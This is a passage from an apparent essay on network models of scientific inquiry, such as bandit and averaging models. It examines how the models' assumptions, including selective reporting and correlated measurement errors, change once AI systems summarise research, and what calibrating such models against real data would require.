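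This defence works well for claims that something is enough to cause an effect. For example, simple arithmetic shows that true but selected studies can mislead listeners who take results at face value. The defence works much less well for claims about how often this happens or how many links a community should cut, because the answers depend on numbers nobody has measured.

A model's code must be correct even to show that an effect is possible. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon published an influential landscape model in 2009, and in 2015 other researchers reported an error in its program. Revised versions supported the model's main conclusion, that a mix of research styles helps a community, but only with qualifications.

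### Assumptions that matter most once an AI takes part

The assumption that networks are fixed is doubtful when people can drop their other sources and rely on an AI. Suppose 20 people each hear only themselves and one AI, while the AI hears everyone and has a starting opinion of its own. In the averaging model with equal weights, the AI has about 34% of the influence on the final belief, compared with 5% if everybody heard everybody. The group's accuracy then depends much more on the AI's, which is an improvement if the AI is far more reliable than the people. If people instead choose AIs that agree with them, they are more likely to split into lasting camps, as in many models where beliefs and links change together.

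A model with only two options may understate the harm of using copies of one AI. If first choices are random, at least one of ten independent inquirers almost always starts by testing the better option, while ten copies, which all choose the same one, do so half the time. With ten options, the chances of starting with the best one fall to 65% and 10%, so variety matters more. But a model with a fixed list of options also leaves out the benefit of an AI that thinks of a new one.

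Real theories also differ from slot machines in that people can agree on what each theory predicts and still prefer different theories. In the combustion simulation of Hallgren and colleagues, the gas observers favoured phlogiston and the mass observers favoured oxygen when they shared only each theory's predictions. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen. An AI that passes on only predictions could therefore preserve a disagreement that would disappear in the basic bandit model.

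If inquirers don't report honestly, the bandit model no longer guarantees that a group will eventually reject a bad new idea. Suppose the new idea, B, is worse, with a success rate of 0.45, and everyone shares a ten-trial study only if B succeeded more often than it failed. An inquirer's own study lowers their count of successes minus failures by one on average, but each neighbour who tests B raises it by about 0.79. Two such neighbours are enough to raise confidence in B on average. In a complete network of ten inquirers who all test B, each inquirer's count rises by about six per round on average, so adding links makes the error worse.

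Borg and colleagues also simulated scientists who hid attacks on their own theory. Communities of these scientists were clearly less successful than honest ones, but when they were large, more sharing made them more likely to agree on the best theory. This is likely because supporters of rival theories still supplied the missing criticism.

The advice to run larger studies depends on experimenters making independent errors. Suppose ten AI experimenters use the same faulty measuring method, which makes B's success rate look like 0.49 instead of 0.55. If each runs 100 trials in a round, their results lower a reader's credence in B from 0.6 to about 0.03 on average. More trials would make the reader more certain of the wrong answer. Relying on a few sources can also weaken a group of AIs. Liu and colleagues found that when language models paid attention to only a few sources, a small number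 of dominant ones determined the group's accuracy.

The propaganda results assume that listeners never ask why someone showed them a study. Selective sharing has much less influence on listeners who do ask. If inquirers in the bandit model asked why a neighbour keeps testing B, they could guess that the neighbour had seen good results they hadn't. Sparse networks would then learn faster, but might lose some of the isolation that protects them. Asking why doesn't guarantee accuracy, because in the cascade model perfectly rational people who infer what others know can still settle on the wrong answer.

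### What calibration would need

To predict how an AI that summarises research would affect one medical specialty, a modeller would need to know how many researchers there are, how large their studies are, how much the treatments might plausibly differ, and who learns from whom. Publication and citation records can supply some of this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a landscape model that Audrey Harnagel calibrated this way. But citations don't show which studies a doctor knows only from an AI summary. For that, the modeller would need the AI's logs, including a record of the studies it left out.

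The modeller would also have to measure how people and AIs revise their beliefs. Dhayalkar did this for small language models, and *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* estimated from data how language models change their answers and used the estimates in a network model. Such measurements soon become outdated because behaviour differs substantially between generations of language models (*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*). The modeller would also need to know how often different AIs make the same mistake on questions in that specialty.

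A calibrated model should predict events that the modeller didn't use to build it. Predicting the final consensus is a weak test, because very different models can produce the same consensus. A stronger test is whether the model also predicts how many researchers are still studying the less popular treatment each year. Giving the AI to randomly chosen research teams would help separate the AI's effects from the effects of whatever leads teams to adopt it.

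A community usually settles a question only once, so to calibrate a model, the modeller would need records from many questions, including some where researchers abandoned an idea that later proved right. Those records will omit good ideas that nobody revived, so the calibrated model would probably underestimate how often communities give up too early.
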